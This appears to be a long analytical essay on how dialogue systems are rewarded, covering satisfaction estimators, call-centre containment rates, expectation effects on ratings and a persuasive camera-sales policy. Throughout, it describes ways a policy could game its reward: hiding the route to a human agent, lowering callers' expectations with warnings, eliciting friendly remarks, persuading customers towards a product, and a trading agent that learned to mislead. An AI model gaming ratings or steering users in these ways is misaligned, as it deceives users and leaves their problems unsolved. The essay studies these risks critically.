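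The guideline requires the caller to succeed, so raters gave this bonus only for changes that helped. The estimator can't apply this condition because it has no information about the caller's goal. It can learn that scores rise when recognition improves, but not that the caller also has to get the right bus.

Another guideline let raters count a task as completed when the system told the caller that a request was outside its range. This is fair to a system that explains its limits clearly, but it also means a dialogue can score well without the caller getting a bus time.

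The simulations could not show whether a policy would learn to influence how callers speak, because the researchers set the error rate in advance. In live calls, a policy might learn to ask narrower questions. Like the ELVIS formula, a quality reward would favour such questions because they improve recognition, even if, as in the Let's Go experiment with opening questions, the share of completed calls did not change significantly.

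Schmitt and colleagues clearly knew that callers adapt, but neither they nor Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues discuss the possibility that a policy could learn to cause this adaptation because it raises the score.

### Estimators that read the conversation

Ultes and Maier (2021) continued the work on recurrent estimators in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*, again training policies for several services in simulation and one with real users. They report higher estimated satisfaction and similar success rates in the simulations.

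Other researchers replaced the recognition features with the words of the conversation. One practical reason, given by Rojas-Barahona (2021) in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, is that commercial speech recognisers often return only a transcript, and text chatbots have no recogniser at all. She trained several neural networks on 400 Let's Go calls with expert scores. The best, a recurrent network, had a recall of 0.55, measured with each call kept whole. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, reached only 0.35 to 0.47. She attributes this to the length of the calls, which needed more memory than her computers had.

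She then used the recurrent network's estimates as a reward in simulated bus calls without recognition errors. On a simple version of the task, both the quality and success rewards led to 99% success. On a harder version with more details to collect, the quality reward led to 97% success and the success reward to 81%, even though the quality estimator did not know the simulated user's goal. This may be because a five-level score distinguishes between failed calls, which gives the policy more to learn from early in training.

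The advantage disappeared when she used the same estimator for Cambridge restaurants. In this preliminary test, the success rate was 44% with the quality reward and 99% with the success reward. An estimator trained on the words of bus calls can misjudge restaurant calls badly, and a policy trained on its ratings can then learn the wrong behavior. The 16-feature estimator avoided this problem because it didn't use the words.

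Later work also moved beyond the bus calls. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) estimated satisfaction for both single turns and whole dialogues. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving simulated users a satisfaction level so that researchers could evaluate systems with them.

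By 2026, some researchers were using general language models to judge satisfaction. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, for example, used one to train customer service agents. These models can detect problems that don't show up in speech recognition counts, such as an answer to the wrong question.

But when an estimator takes the conversation itself as input, the opinions callers express may also affect its score. If callers who say "that's great, thank you" tend to have high scores, a system can raise its reward by getting more callers to say it, perhaps by sounding confident or ending with a friendly question. Such remarks would not have changed the 16-feature estimator's score.

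Giving the estimator information about the user's goal could reduce this risk. *Schema Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* uses the task's schema, a list of the details that matter for the task, such as area and price. An estimator with such a list, or with the list of requirements in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, can give a low score to a restaurant in the wrong part of town, even if the caller sounds delighted with it.

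## Commercial phone systems and the containment rate

The Ulm researchers needed people to listen to calls before a program could learn to score them. A company with an automated phone line can calculate its containment rate, the share of calls that end without a transfer to a human agent, directly from its call records. Fewer transfers save money, so companies have a reason to want a high rate. But a caller who hangs up in frustration counts as contained, just like one who got what they needed.

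### Three rates from the same calls

Some companies look at the automation rate instead. *One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012) defines it as the share of calls in which the system dealt with the caller's reason for calling. In practice, whether a call counts as automated depends on the category the system logs for it. If a failed repair is logged under a category that counts as automated, the automation rate will be higher than objective task success.

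Suppose 1,000 customers call an internet provider because their connection has failed. The system takes them through restarting the modem and logs a call as automated if the caller reaches the end of the instructions. The provider then removes the option of pressing zero for an agent, and 100 callers who would have pressed it hang up instead.

| | With the zero option | Without it |
|---|---|---|
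| Finished the instructions, connection fixed | 400 | 400 |
| Finished the instructions, connection not fixed | 100 | 100 |
| Gave up and hung up | 200 | 300 |
| Transferred to an agent | 300 | 200 |
| **Containment rate** | 70% | 80% |
| **Automation rate, from the log** | 50% | 50% |
| **Objective task success of the system** | 40% | 40% |

The containment rate rises by ten points, but the system fixes no more connections than before. If agents solve 90% of the problems that reach them, the number of customers with a working connection falls from 670 to 580.

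The automation rate doesn't rise with the extra hang-ups, but it includes 100 people who are still offline. It can also be too low, because someone who hears a recorded message about a local outage may hang up satisfied before finishing any instructions.

### What an agent costs

*How to outsmart automated phone systems* (The Seattle Times, 2005) cites a consultant's estimate that a company might spend 50 cents to $1 a minute on a call with an agent and 5 cents a minute on an automated one. In *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'*, an ABC News report, Berman (2005) put the automated cost at less than 15 cents and the cost of an agent in India at about 40 cents. On either estimate, an American agent could cost several times as much as the software.

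If a call with an agent takes six minutes at 75 cents a minute, the internet provider saves $450 by avoiding 100 transfers. That saving appears in this month's accounts, but the revenue lost from annoyed customers may appear much later, when they switch providers, and the company may not connect the loss with the missing option to press zero for an agent.

### What happened when reporters pressed zero

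The Seattle Times tested the phone systems of about 60 companies and government agencies. Some hung up on callers who pressed zero, and others responded as if they hadn't understood. At Macy's, callers had to keep pressing zero and ignore the voice saying it couldn't understand. A Macy's spokeswoman said the company didn't want its customers "hunting and pecking for a way to reach someone", and that within a month its first menu would explain how to reach a person.

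Other reports describe similar obstacles to reaching an agent. Berman advised Sony callers to say "agent" repeatedly, and CBS News found that Discover Card customers had to press the star key several times.

These reports document that some systems hid the route to an agent or refused the first request for one, but they don't establish why. The Seattle Times called the confusion feigned, but a system with no instruction for the zero key might give the same error message without anyone having planned it. Consultants told the paper that companies were tempted to remove the option because callers swamped the main desk with questions that staff there couldn't answer. Howard Lee, whose firm monitored call centres, said that many companies used automated systems just to delay their response so that they could handle more calls. Lee was in a position to know, but his claim about motives is still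 an allegation.

Long waits can also wear callers out. The reporters needed 16½ minutes to reach a person at United Airlines, even with shortcuts. Such a wait can raise the containment rate if the company counts a transfer only when an agent answers, because callers who give up in the queue are then counted as contained. They aren't if the company counts the transfer when the caller joins the queue.

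### The list that became GetHuman

Paul English, a Boston software engineer and a founder of the travel site Kayak, published a "cheat sheet" of ways to get past these systems. His blog post of summer 2005 covered a handful of companies, according to *Your Call Should Be Important to Us, but It's Not* (Taylor, 2006). By November it covered more than 100, and English told NPR (2005) that it had received over a million hits in a few months. Some of the codes came from the companies' own employees. *Like a Circle in a Spiral* (Bailor, 2006) reported that the response led him to launch the volunteer-run site gethuman.com in February 2006.

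The list taught callers to exploit the systems' rules. A copy published by Institutional Investor advised them to press zero repeatedly, because many systems put a caller through after a few invalid entries. Callers who followed this advice lowered the containment rate even though the service had not become worse. So what callers learn can raise or lower the rate, depending on who teaches them.

Angel.com, which sold automated phone systems, replied that callers who press zero at the first prompt end up in the most general queue, wait longest and then have to be transferred. It added that people who use automation for simple requests leave agents free for difficult ones. Both points are reasonable, and English agreed that the systems worked well for some tasks, such as checking when a flight would arrive. The dispute was about whether callers should be able to decide for themselves. According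 to a Boston Globe article reproduced on Loose Wire Blog, English wanted zero to work at any time and callers to be able to rate the system after every call. Angel.com's chief executive partly shared his view, since he advised companies never to hide the option of speaking to an agent.

### Researchers who distrusted the call log

Some of the strongest criticism of phone-system statistics came from inside the industry. SpeechCycle, a New York company, built phone systems that helped cable customers repair their television and internet service. In *How am I Doing?* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2010), its researchers rejected two assumptions that they said most people in the call-centre industry made: that call-log statistics can measure performance effectively, and that a single number can express it.

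They describe a caller who said "Cannot send e-mail". The system walked him through sending an e-mail to himself, treated the problem as fixed, and asked whether he needed anything else. He said yes and, when asked for the reason, repeated "Cannot send e-mail". The system took him through the same steps again, until he realised he was in a loop and asked for an agent.

The failure in this call was the repair that hadn't worked, but a containment rate would instead count the caller's transfer to an agent as the failure. If he had hung up after the first attempt and called back the next day, the log could have shown a successful automated call followed by an unrelated new one.

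The company also developed a rating called Caller Experience. *A Handsome Set of Metrics to Measure Utterance Classification Performance* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a subjective measure of how well the system treated the caller, and relates it to how accurately the system classified what callers said. Evanini and colleagues had presented the rating in 2008, along with a way to predict it automatically, much as the Ulm researchers later did with interaction quality. A patent application, *System and Method for Robust Evaluation of the User Experience* (Dayanidhi, Evanini and colleagues, 2010), presents it as a single number for evaluating a phone system. Several of the same people wrote the chapter that rejects relying on a single number, so they presumably meant the rating to be used alongside other measures.

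Paek (2007), in *Toward Evaluation that Leads to Best Practices*, contrasted academic researchers, who wanted measures for comparing different systems, with engineers in industry, who concentrated on best practices and on giving their customers a return on investment. Paek argued that industry needed comparable measures too. After finding problems with four candidate measures, he proposed statistically combining the results of many studies, whatever measure each had used, to find which design practices work. This would give designers better evidence than habit does. But if most of the studies measured containment, the method could identify hiding the option to reach a human agent as a best practice.

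### Choosing call flows by their savings

SpeechCycle's largest experiments used a reward based on money. The company's method, Contender, tests alternative designs on live callers. A designer who is unsure which of three prompts works best puts all three into the system, which picks one at random for each call. An analysis program then compares the results and sends more calls to the alternatives that are more likely to be best. It keeps sending a few calls to the others, because the best choice may change if the callers or their reasons for calling change. Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale experiments on data-driven design of commercial spoken dialog systems*, compare Contender to reinforcement learning.

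The reward is

R = T_A × A − T

where A is the automation rate, T is the average length of a call, and T_A is a factor that depends on agents' pay and on the cost of hosting and phone lines.

The formula is easier to understand as a calculation of savings. If a call to an agent costs C dollars and a minute with the automated system costs c dollars, the system saves about C × A − c × T per call. Dividing this by c gives the reward, with T_A = C/c. At $4.50 for an agent's call and 5 cents for an automated minute, T_A is 90 minutes. One extra automated call in every 100 is then worth 0.9 minutes per call, so a prompt that achieved this would raise the reward even if it made every call 50 seconds longer.

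Contender's reward has the same form as the Cambridge researchers' reward and Levin and Pieraccini's weighted total, in which the designer chooses the weights. *Value-Based Optimal Decision for Dialog Systems* (2006), a later paper by Levin and Pieraccini, again treats a system's decisions as a question of value. In Contender, the weights come from the company's costs, so the caller's time counts only because the company pays for the line.

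Suendermann and Pieraccini knew of measures that predict callers' opinions, including PARADISE and Caller Experience. They write that the companies paying for industrial systems often insist on "metrics directly tied to the savings". It is also impractical to listen to hundreds of thousands of calls.

By 2012, the company had run 233 of these experiments on 39 million calls. The table shows some of them, with the difference between the best and worst alternatives:

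| What the experiment varied | Calls | Extra automated calls a month |
|---|---|---|
| How the TV system asked about the problem | 13,477,810 | 40,362 |
| Whether callers opted in (TV and internet) | 6,865,929 | 31,764 |
| Order of steps for rebooting a cable box | 4,322,428 | 28,975 |
| Prediction of TV outages | 2,758,963 | 8,198 |
| Paths through internet troubleshooting | 275,248 | 5,568 |

(The paper gives only a few words for each experiment, so the descriptions in the first column are partly interpretation.)

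If the calls in the first row came in over a year, the best alternative automated about 3.6 percentage points more of them than the worst. Suendermann and Pieraccini estimate that their ten best experiments together gained about 100,000 automated calls a month. This estimate is probably too high, because they calculate each gain against the worst alternative, which a designer wouldn't always have chosen. They call the result an upper bound and warn that gains from several experiments in the same system don't simply add up.

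If most of the calls logged as "automated" ended with a working television, callers gained as well, because many of them got their service back without waiting for an agent. The paper doesn't report checking the log against what happened after the call.

The reward could also favour a repair that doesn't last. Suppose prompt X gets 50 of 100 callers to the end of the instructions and fixes the problem for all 50. Prompt Y gets 60 to the end but fixes the problem for only 40. Y has the higher automation rate, and its calls might be shorter too. When the 20 callers whose problems Y didn't fix call back, the system assigns each of them to X or Y at random, so X handles about half of the repeat calls that Y caused. If a repeat call also ends after the instructions, it counts as another automated call.

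### When a transfer is the right outcome

A system can also choose when to transfer a caller to an operator. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) combined a prediction of whether a call was likely to fail with a model of how busy the operators were, and the system used both to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a transfer. For example, if a call has a 70% chance of failing, the system should probably transfer the caller at once when an operator is free, but another question may be worth trying when the queue is 20 minutes long. They tested the procedure on logged calls, which shows what it would have decided but not how callers would have reacted.

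Horvitz and Paek (2007) applied machine learning to the same decision for calls within Microsoft, where human receptionists backed up the automated system. In *Online Call Quality Monitoring for Automating Agent-Based Call Centers*, Kim (2007) wanted to detect problem calls early enough to bring in an agent. Kim, who worked for the call-centre company Convergys, wrote that most callers prefer agents, but more agents make the centre much more expensive to run.

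A timely transfer can be a success under these methods, but it always counts against the system under a containment target, even when the system has no chance of solving the problem.

### Callers who learn not to ask

A caller's opinion has no direct effect on the containment rate, but the rate can rise if callers learn that asking for help is pointless.

In the invented example, the internet provider had 1,000 callers, of whom 300 went to an agent. Suppose 100 of those 300 have learned from earlier calls that reaching an agent takes too long, and stop calling. The system still keeps 700 callers away from agents, but now out of 900, so the containment rate rises from 70% to 78% and the automation rate from 50% to 56%. Even the objective success rate rises, from 40% to 44%, although the system fixes the same 400 connections and 100 people no longer get help from anyone. The people who gave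 up are missing from the record, like Levow's callers who stopped asking about Canadian weather.

Contender would be unlikely to learn to discourage callers in this way. It picks a prompt at random for each call, so a customer who learns something from one prompt may hear the other next time, and what they learned affects both scores. Random assignment also keeps callers' growing experience from favouring either prompt. A manager who compares this month's containment rate with last month's doesn't have these safeguards. If a new menu drives away the people who most need an agent, the rate will rise and look like an improvement.

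Suendermann and Pieraccini recognised that the best alternative could change when the caller population changed, but they didn't discuss whether the system itself might cause such a change. Because of the reward they used, that possibility mattered less for Contender's choices than for the companies that read the monthly totals.

Within a single call, however, Contender could learn to influence callers. One of its largest gains came from the "opt in" experiment, which presumably tested ways of getting people to accept automated help. A clearer explanation of what the system can do would benefit callers, and so might a true warning about the queue. But an exaggerated warning could raise the automation rate just as much, and it would then earn the same reward. The Seattle Times found that phone systems often announced exaggerated waiting times, although it had no evidence that companies did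 this to keep callers away from agents.

### What counts as resolved in 2026

Companies now sell AI agents that hold open conversations by phone or chat, but buyers still have to decide which conversations count as successes. Sellers define "containment" differently. *How to Measure AI Agent Performance in the Contact Center* (Goerz, 2026), written for the software company Rasa, uses "deflection" for conversations handled without a human agent and reserves "containment" for those resolved without a follow-up through another channel. Parloa's *Call center efficiency* treats containment as a measure of volume, so a rising rate doesn't confirm that anyone's problem was solved. Two products' containment rates may therefore not be comparable.

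Parloa adds two checks, the solution rate and the re-contact rate. The solution rate is the share of contained conversations that resolved the problem without further contact. In the invented example with the zero option, that is 400 out of 700, or 57%. The re-contact rate is the share of customers who contact the company again within 24 to 48 hours. According to Parloa, high containment with a low solution rate is the most common sign that a system is ending conversations without solving problems.

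Microsoft (2026) recommends first-contact resolution, which requires the customer's issue to be fully resolved without a callback, transfer or follow-up. It puts the industry average at 70–75% and says that centres with high rates have satisfaction scores 30% higher than centres that struggle with repeat contacts. This correlation between centres doesn't show that satisfaction would rise if a centre improved its rate by making agents harder to reach. The definition also counts a transfer as a failure, even if the agent then solves the problem within minutes.

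Buyers can change both how the system is evaluated and when it offers a human agent. AWS's *Performance evaluations of self-service interactions in Amazon Connect* explains how they can write their own criteria for whether an automated conversation resolved the issue. LivePerson's *Why use an Auto Escalation dialog?* recommends that a bot offer a human agent at the customer's fourth wrong answer, but the buyer can choose another number. A company that chose the tenth would probably get fewer transfers and more hang-ups.

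These choices matter more if the seller's income depends on them. Suppose a seller charges $1 for every conversation that ends without a transfer and isn't followed by another contact within 48 hours. Of the 700 contained callers in the example, 400 have a working connection and 300 don't. If half of those 300 call back within 48 hours, the seller bills $550, including $150 for people it didn't help. It would earn more if fewer people called back, whether because their connections worked or because they had given up.

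A survey at the end of the call wouldn't catch all of these cases, because a customer may not know yet whether the repair will last. The company could instead contact a random sample of customers, including those who hung up, a few days later and ask whether their internet is working.

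## How expectations, framing and order change ratings

A satisfaction rating depends on what the customer expected and how strictly they judge, as well as on the service, so nobody can check it the way a customer can check an internet connection by opening a web page. People have rated the same system differently after hearing different descriptions of it, and they also rate identical dialogues differently without such prompting. There is less evidence that ratings depend on order, and most of it comes from outside speech research.

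### One navigation system, two descriptions

Jokinen and Hurtig tested MUMS, a handheld guide to public transport in Helsinki. Users could speak to it or mark places on a touch-screen map, and it answered with speech and graphics. The 17 participants had never used such a system and first had a 15-minute lesson (Jokinen 2007, *Usability in Location-Based Services*). The researchers told one group that MUMS was a speech system that also accepted touch, and the other that it was a touch system that could also hold a spoken dialogue. Both groups then did the same tasks.

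Each participant filled in the same form twice, once after the lesson to record their expectations and once after the tasks. The questions covered six areas:

- the speech and graphical interface
- how the system functioned and how consistent it was
- whether its responses were appropriate
- whether it took the user into account and made the task easy
- willingness to use it in future
- the overall impression

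The two groups differed in how they judged several features:

| | Told it was a speech system | Told it was a touch system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More likely to find it slow | Less likely to find it slow |
| Map | Found it pleasant and intuitive | More critical, and rated it below their expectations |
| Speech | Disappointed with speech on its own | Found it slightly better than expected |
| Understanding the user | Less satisfied | More satisfied |

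Each group gave more favorable ratings to the feature that the researchers had presented as an extra. Jokinen suggests that people who think they are using a speech system expect it to communicate as fluently as a person, so they notice delays more. The system's response time did not depend on whether users spoke or touched the screen, and speech recognition worked about equally well for both groups.

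This evidence is suggestive but not strong. With seventeen people, each group had only eight or nine, and Jokinen reports the direction of the differences but not their size. The descriptions may also have changed what people did. If the speech group spoke more often, they would have met more recognition errors even at the same error rate, and their lower ratings would partly reflect a worse experience. A cleaner test would fix how people used the system and vary only the description.

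Jokinen proposes measuring how much each feature matters by the difference between what users expected and what they experienced. This difference can show designers what disappointed users, which for the MUMS system was mainly its speed. But lower expectations would reduce that disappointment just as much as a faster system would.

### The same dialogue, different scores

People can also disagree after hearing the same description. In *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009), 25 people carried out the same five scripted conversations with a restaurant guide. A hidden human played the system's prompts, including deliberate misunderstandings. After every turn, participants rated the dialogue so far from 1 to 5.

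People's ratings of one dialogue already ranged from 3 to 5 after the first turn, and they disagreed more when errors occurred. Most people lowered their rating after an error, but some raised it. In interviews, those who raised it said they liked how the system had offered help and rephrased its question.

Wolters, Gödde and colleagues, in *Finding Patterns in User Quality Judgements*, used a clustering program to sort the same 25 people by their rating habits. It produced a group of 13 critical users and a group of 12 positive ones. These were their average ratings after each kind of error:

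| Error | Critical users | Positive users |
|---|---|---|
| The system understood only part of the reply | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| The system did not understand the reply | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| The system extracted the wrong information | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Some difference in these ratings was inevitable, since the program used them to form the groups. But the positive users also rated the system better overall in the final questionnaire, which the program had not used. The groups did not differ significantly in task success, experience with dialogue systems, attitude to them, affinity with technology or short-term memory. So a company could not easily use such information to tell which callers were strict.

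An average rating can rise because critical callers stop using the service. Suppose a service has equal numbers of critical and positive callers, with the average ratings in the table. When the system fails to understand a caller, the average rating is 3.25. If half of the critical callers leave, that average rises to 3.5, although the system is just as likely to misunderstand the remaining callers.

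Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010), in *Issues in Predicting User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues*, asked how such individual differences affect the chances of building one prediction model for all users. One answer is to predict the spread of ratings instead of a single correct score, as Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues (2009) did in *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models*. That helps when evaluating a system, but a system that learns to maximise its average rating can still raise that average if its strictest callers stop using it.

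### What came before, and how the call ended

Someone who tries two systems may rate the second differently because they have had practice or are comparing it with the first. *Usability Measures for Telephone Services* describes avoiding practice effects by giving each system to a different group and matching participants across the groups on characteristics such as sex and region. However, good matches are hard to find, and if one person drops out, the researchers lose the pair.

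Engelbrecht and colleagues instead varied the order of the five conversations. This spreads any order effect across the conversations but does not measure it. To measure it, they would have had to compare each conversation's ratings when it came first with its ratings when it came last. With 25 people, only about five would have had each conversation first, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

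Research on judging in other fields gives a reason to expect that order affects ratings. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments (2014)* reports that going first tends to hurt good performances and help bad ones, and proposes that this happens because judges are still calibrating their scale. Gymnastics coaches use this effect by sending out their best performer last. Callers may similarly rate a phone system more highly after using a poor one.

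This could matter when a system learns from live callers, because people who call throughout training hear its worst behaviour first. Their ratings might rise partly because the early calls lowered their standards. Researchers could check this by asking new callers to rate the finished policy.

The evidence on how experience affects ratings is mixed. Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, review a 1985 study in which people viewed an office speech system more favourably after using it. They also cite a 1993 study in which users' experience affected how acceptable they found a system, but its vocabulary size did not. With MUMS, however, experienced users were more critical, and less experienced ones cared more about its novelty than about practical problems. Ratings based on novelty may fall as the novelty wears off, even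 if callers are getting better at using the system, as NJFun's callers may have done.

Long-term records of real use can show how callers' behaviour changes, but not necessarily how their opinions change. *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests and long-term pilot studies* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) reports 30 months of data from a telephone bus timetable system. Early use differed significantly from later use, for example in how often callers asked for help. The ratings came from separate usability tests, whose results also differed significantly from those of real use. A reward fitted to such tests may therefore suit regular callers badly.

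The order of events within a call may also matter. Hoffmann and Hosch note in *Predicting serial position effects and judgment errors in retrospective evaluations from memory recall* that the first, last and most outstanding moments often have a lasting influence on how people judge an experience. Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin review possible uses of such effects in computer interfaces. Neither work deals specifically with phone systems, but Engelbrecht and colleagues found that users were fairly forgiving once a problem had passed.

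In their experiment, the rating after one turn accounted for about 30% of the variance in the next rating, and for only 8% two turns later. Some carry-over was built in, since people were rating the dialogue so far. The hidden Markov model treats this carry-over as a probability. It updates its estimate of the user's opinion after each event:

P(new opinion | event) ∝ P(event | new opinion) × Σ P(new opinion | old opinion) × P(old opinion)

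The sum runs over all the opinions the user might have held before. As an invented example, suppose that users are either satisfied or dissatisfied and have a 90% chance of staying as they are from one turn to the next. Errors accompany 10% of satisfied turns and 40% of dissatisfied ones. After an error, a user who had an 80% chance of being satisfied now has a 42% chance, and one who had a 40% chance now has a 15% chance. The model therefore predicts different ratings for the same error, depending on how the call has gone so far.

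If later moments count for more, a system rewarded for the final rating could gain by ending with something easy and pleasant. It might thank the caller warmly or ask one last question whose answer it is sure to understand. The caller would spend longer on the phone without getting a better answer.

### Questionnaires that include expectations

Hone and Graham wanted to replace improvised surveys with a tested questionnaire, which they called SASSI. They collected 50 statements about speech systems, such as "the system is easy to use", and asked users of eight systems how strongly they agreed with each, on a seven-point scale. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 214 questionnaires. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together. This left 34 statements in six scales:

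| Scale | Statements | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System response accuracy | 9 | "The system is accurate" | 0.90 |
| Likeability | 9 | "I enjoyed using the system" | 0.91 |
| Cognitive demand | 5 | "I felt tense using the system" | 0.88 |
| Annoyance | 5 | "The interaction with the system is boring" | 0.77 |
| Habitability | 4 | "I always knew what to say to the system" | 0.75 |
| Speed | 2 | "The system responds too slowly" | 0.69 |

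Consistency here means Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers within a scale agree more closely. Separate scales are better than adding up unrelated answers because a designer can see whether people disliked a system's speed or its mistakes, but expectations still influence the answers.

The accuracy scale includes the statement "The system didn't always do what I expected". Someone who expects mistakes may disagree with it even if the system makes many, which raises the accuracy score. If a warning changed this answer by three points and left the other eight unchanged, the scale's average would rise by a third of a point without any change in recognition. The ELVIS survey had a similar question. UXPA Magazine's *Point, Counterpoint* describes another measure of speech usability, which covers how far a system's voice meets existing expectations, including those from television and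 radio.

Habitability is the match between how the system works and how the user thinks it works. It can therefore rise when callers learn which phrases the system accepts or when the system accepts more phrases.

It is debatable whether expectations are a flaw in these measures. Hone and Graham say that a good measure should be free from "contamination" by factors it is not meant to measure. But Engelbrecht and colleagues cite a definition by Jekosch in which quality depends on comparing what users perceive with what they desire, which makes a user's standards part of quality.

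But what users want can differ from what they expect. A caller who has heard that a bus information line is unreliable may expect a wrong answer and still want the right one. SASSI has separate statements about the two, so researchers could check whether a new greeting changed only users' expectations. In Hone and Graham's data, however, both statements belonged to the same scale with almost equal weight, so users may not separate the two clearly.

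A greeting that made people more lenient on every question could leave their answers just as consistent, so high consistency does not solve this problem. Hone and Graham acknowledged that they still had to test SASSI's validity and collect typical scores for comparison. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, found that researchers rarely validated their subjective measures, including those used with PARADISE.

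Questionnaires can also miss real changes. Hone and Graham cite a large 1999 study of a telephone banking service in which overall ratings did not differ between versions with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy. If ratings barely change when recognition improves but do change with callers' expectations, it is easier to raise the score by changing those expectations.

### A warning that beats a better recogniser

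Suppose satisfaction is simply experience minus expectation, with both on a scale from 1 to 10. A company running a bus information line can install a slightly better recogniser or add a greeting that says "I often misunderstand people, so please be patient." The figures are invented:

| | Expectation | Experience | Satisfaction | Callers given the right bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 70% |
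| Better recogniser | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 75% |
| Original system with warning | 5.5 | 5.9 | +0.4 | 70% |

The warning makes the experience slightly worse because callers have to listen to it. It still raises satisfaction by 1.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the recogniser, even though it doesn't help more callers get the right bus.

This can happen even if expectations count less than experience. If satisfaction is experience minus *k* times expectation, the recogniser scores 6.5 − 7*k* and the warning scores 5.9 − 5.5*k*, so the warning scores higher whenever *k* is above 0.4. That threshold is not an estimate for real callers, and *k* could even be negative. People who expect a good system may interpret an ambiguous reply generously, in which case a warning would lower their ratings.

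A warning can also help callers complete their task. *Skyrocketing expectations* describes the well-known difficulty of getting users to understand a dialogue system's limits and avoid language it can't handle. A greeting such as "Please name one stop at a time" might lower expectations and help more callers find the right bus. An honest warning may be worth giving even if task success stays the same, because some callers will decide to look up the timetable online instead.

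### What a policy would need to learn this

A dialogue policy could learn to give the warning if it could choose between greetings and its reward included the caller's rating. It would only have to try both greetings and receive higher ratings on calls with the warning.

Testing this would take few calls if the effect were as large as in the example. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 32 calls with each greeting would give an 80% chance of detecting the 1.4-point difference at the usual significance level. By comparison, the Cambridge researchers trained their policies on hundreds of live calls.

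ELVIS and NJFun could choose how to open a call, but neither used callers' ratings as its reward. Some of the Cambridge policies did, but they had few ways to change what callers expected. A system that could choose its greeting and was rewarded with callers' ratings would have an incentive to raise those ratings by changing what callers expect.

Adding task success to the reward would not remove that incentive. With either greeting, 70% of callers get the right bus, so the reward for success is the same, and the greeting with the higher rating still gets the higher total reward. A designer could choose the greeting in advance, but the system might have other opportunities to lower expectations, like the warning before a search in the music-player example. A system that composes its own sentences could lower expectations in any turn.

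The effect would probably be strongest among new callers. According to Speech Technology's *Great Expectations*, most users have so little experience of speech systems that they work out the rules as they go. Regular callers can judge from past calls whether the warning is true, so the warning may soon stop affecting their ratings. But training a policy mainly on first calls would not teach it to stop giving the warning.

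## Dialogue policies rewarded for persuading the user

A system rewarded with user ratings might learn to change callers' expectations without anyone intending it. Some researchers deliberately rewarded systems for changing the other party's mind or for winning at the other party's expense. One group trained a sales system to steer customers towards a particular camera, and another trained a trading agent that learned to mislead its opponent. Both groups used ordinary reinforcement learning, years before large language models.

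### Selling camera A

*Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2014) began with recordings of 34 role-played sales conversations. Three people who had worked in an appliance store played the salespeople, and 19 others played customers choosing between five cameras. Each customer first picked a favourite from the catalogue and named the feature that mattered most to them, such as price. The salesperson knew neither answer and tried to sell camera A.

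The salespeople often used framing, which here means describing a product in emotionally loaded words. One said that camera A performed like a single-lens camera but fitted in a pocket. Another warned that buyers of the small camera B might regret its picture quality.

At each turn, the system chose a type of utterance, such as a question or an answer, and could combine it with a framing. The researchers kept only the 13 combinations that were common enough in the recordings. The system could therefore praise cameras A, B and E or criticise A, but it could not criticise A's rivals, although the human salespeople had done so.

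### A reward for the sale

The reward at each turn was

r = (Sat + PS + N) / 3

- **Sat** is the customer's satisfaction, from 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.
- **PS**, persuasive success, is 1 if the customer decides to buy camera A and 0 otherwise.
- **N**, naturalness, is the probability of the latest moves given the previous ones, estimated from the recordings.

Hiraoka and colleagues used satisfaction to represent the customer's goal because customers want different things. Some want a recommendation, while others only want information.

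During training, models fitted to the recordings predicted the first two terms. The satisfaction model's only inputs were how often the system asked questions and how often it made offers or promises, so a policy could raise predicted satisfaction just by changing these frequencies.

The sale counts for a lot in this formula. Suppose naturalness is 0.1:

| Outcome | Satisfaction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
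| Customer buys camera B and is delighted | 5 | 0.37 |
| Customer buys camera A and feels neutral | 3 | 0.53 |
| Customer buys camera A and is dissatisfied | 1 | 0.37 |

Selling camera A adds as much to the reward as raising satisfaction from the bottom of the scale to the top. No term in the reward measures whether the camera suits the customer. In one recording, a customer wanted to photograph tennis and landscapes, and the salesperson admitted that camera A had no strong zoom. A system that sold this customer camera A and left them pleased would get a high reward, even if another camera would have taken better tennis pictures.

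### Customers a policy can convince

Unlike the music player's simulated user, the simulated customer had opinions that the system could change. The program tracked whether the customer was convinced that each camera met their most important requirement. The probability of being convinced at the next turn was

P(C*ₜ₊₁* | C*ₜ*, F*ₜ*, G*ₜ*, S)

Here C is whether the customer is convinced, F is the system's framing, G is its type of utterance and S is the camera the customer originally preferred. As an invented example, suppose praising camera A raises the chance of convincing a customer from 10% to 30%, and convinced customers are 40 percentage points more likely to buy it than unconvinced ones. The praise then makes a sale 8 percentage points more likely, and the policy can learn this from the reward.

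The researchers trained one policy with framing and one without, each on 10,000 simulated conversations. In simulation, both satisfied customers better than a policy that chose at random, but only the one with framing sold camera A more often.

Thirteen people then had four conversations each, in random order. One used the learned policy with framing, one used the learned policy without framing, and one used a random policy. In the other, the paper's first author chose the system's moves. A hidden human interpreted what participants said and picked suitable sentences from the recordings. The learned policy with framing earned more reward than the other two policies and about as much as the author. The learned policy without framing did no better than the random policy.

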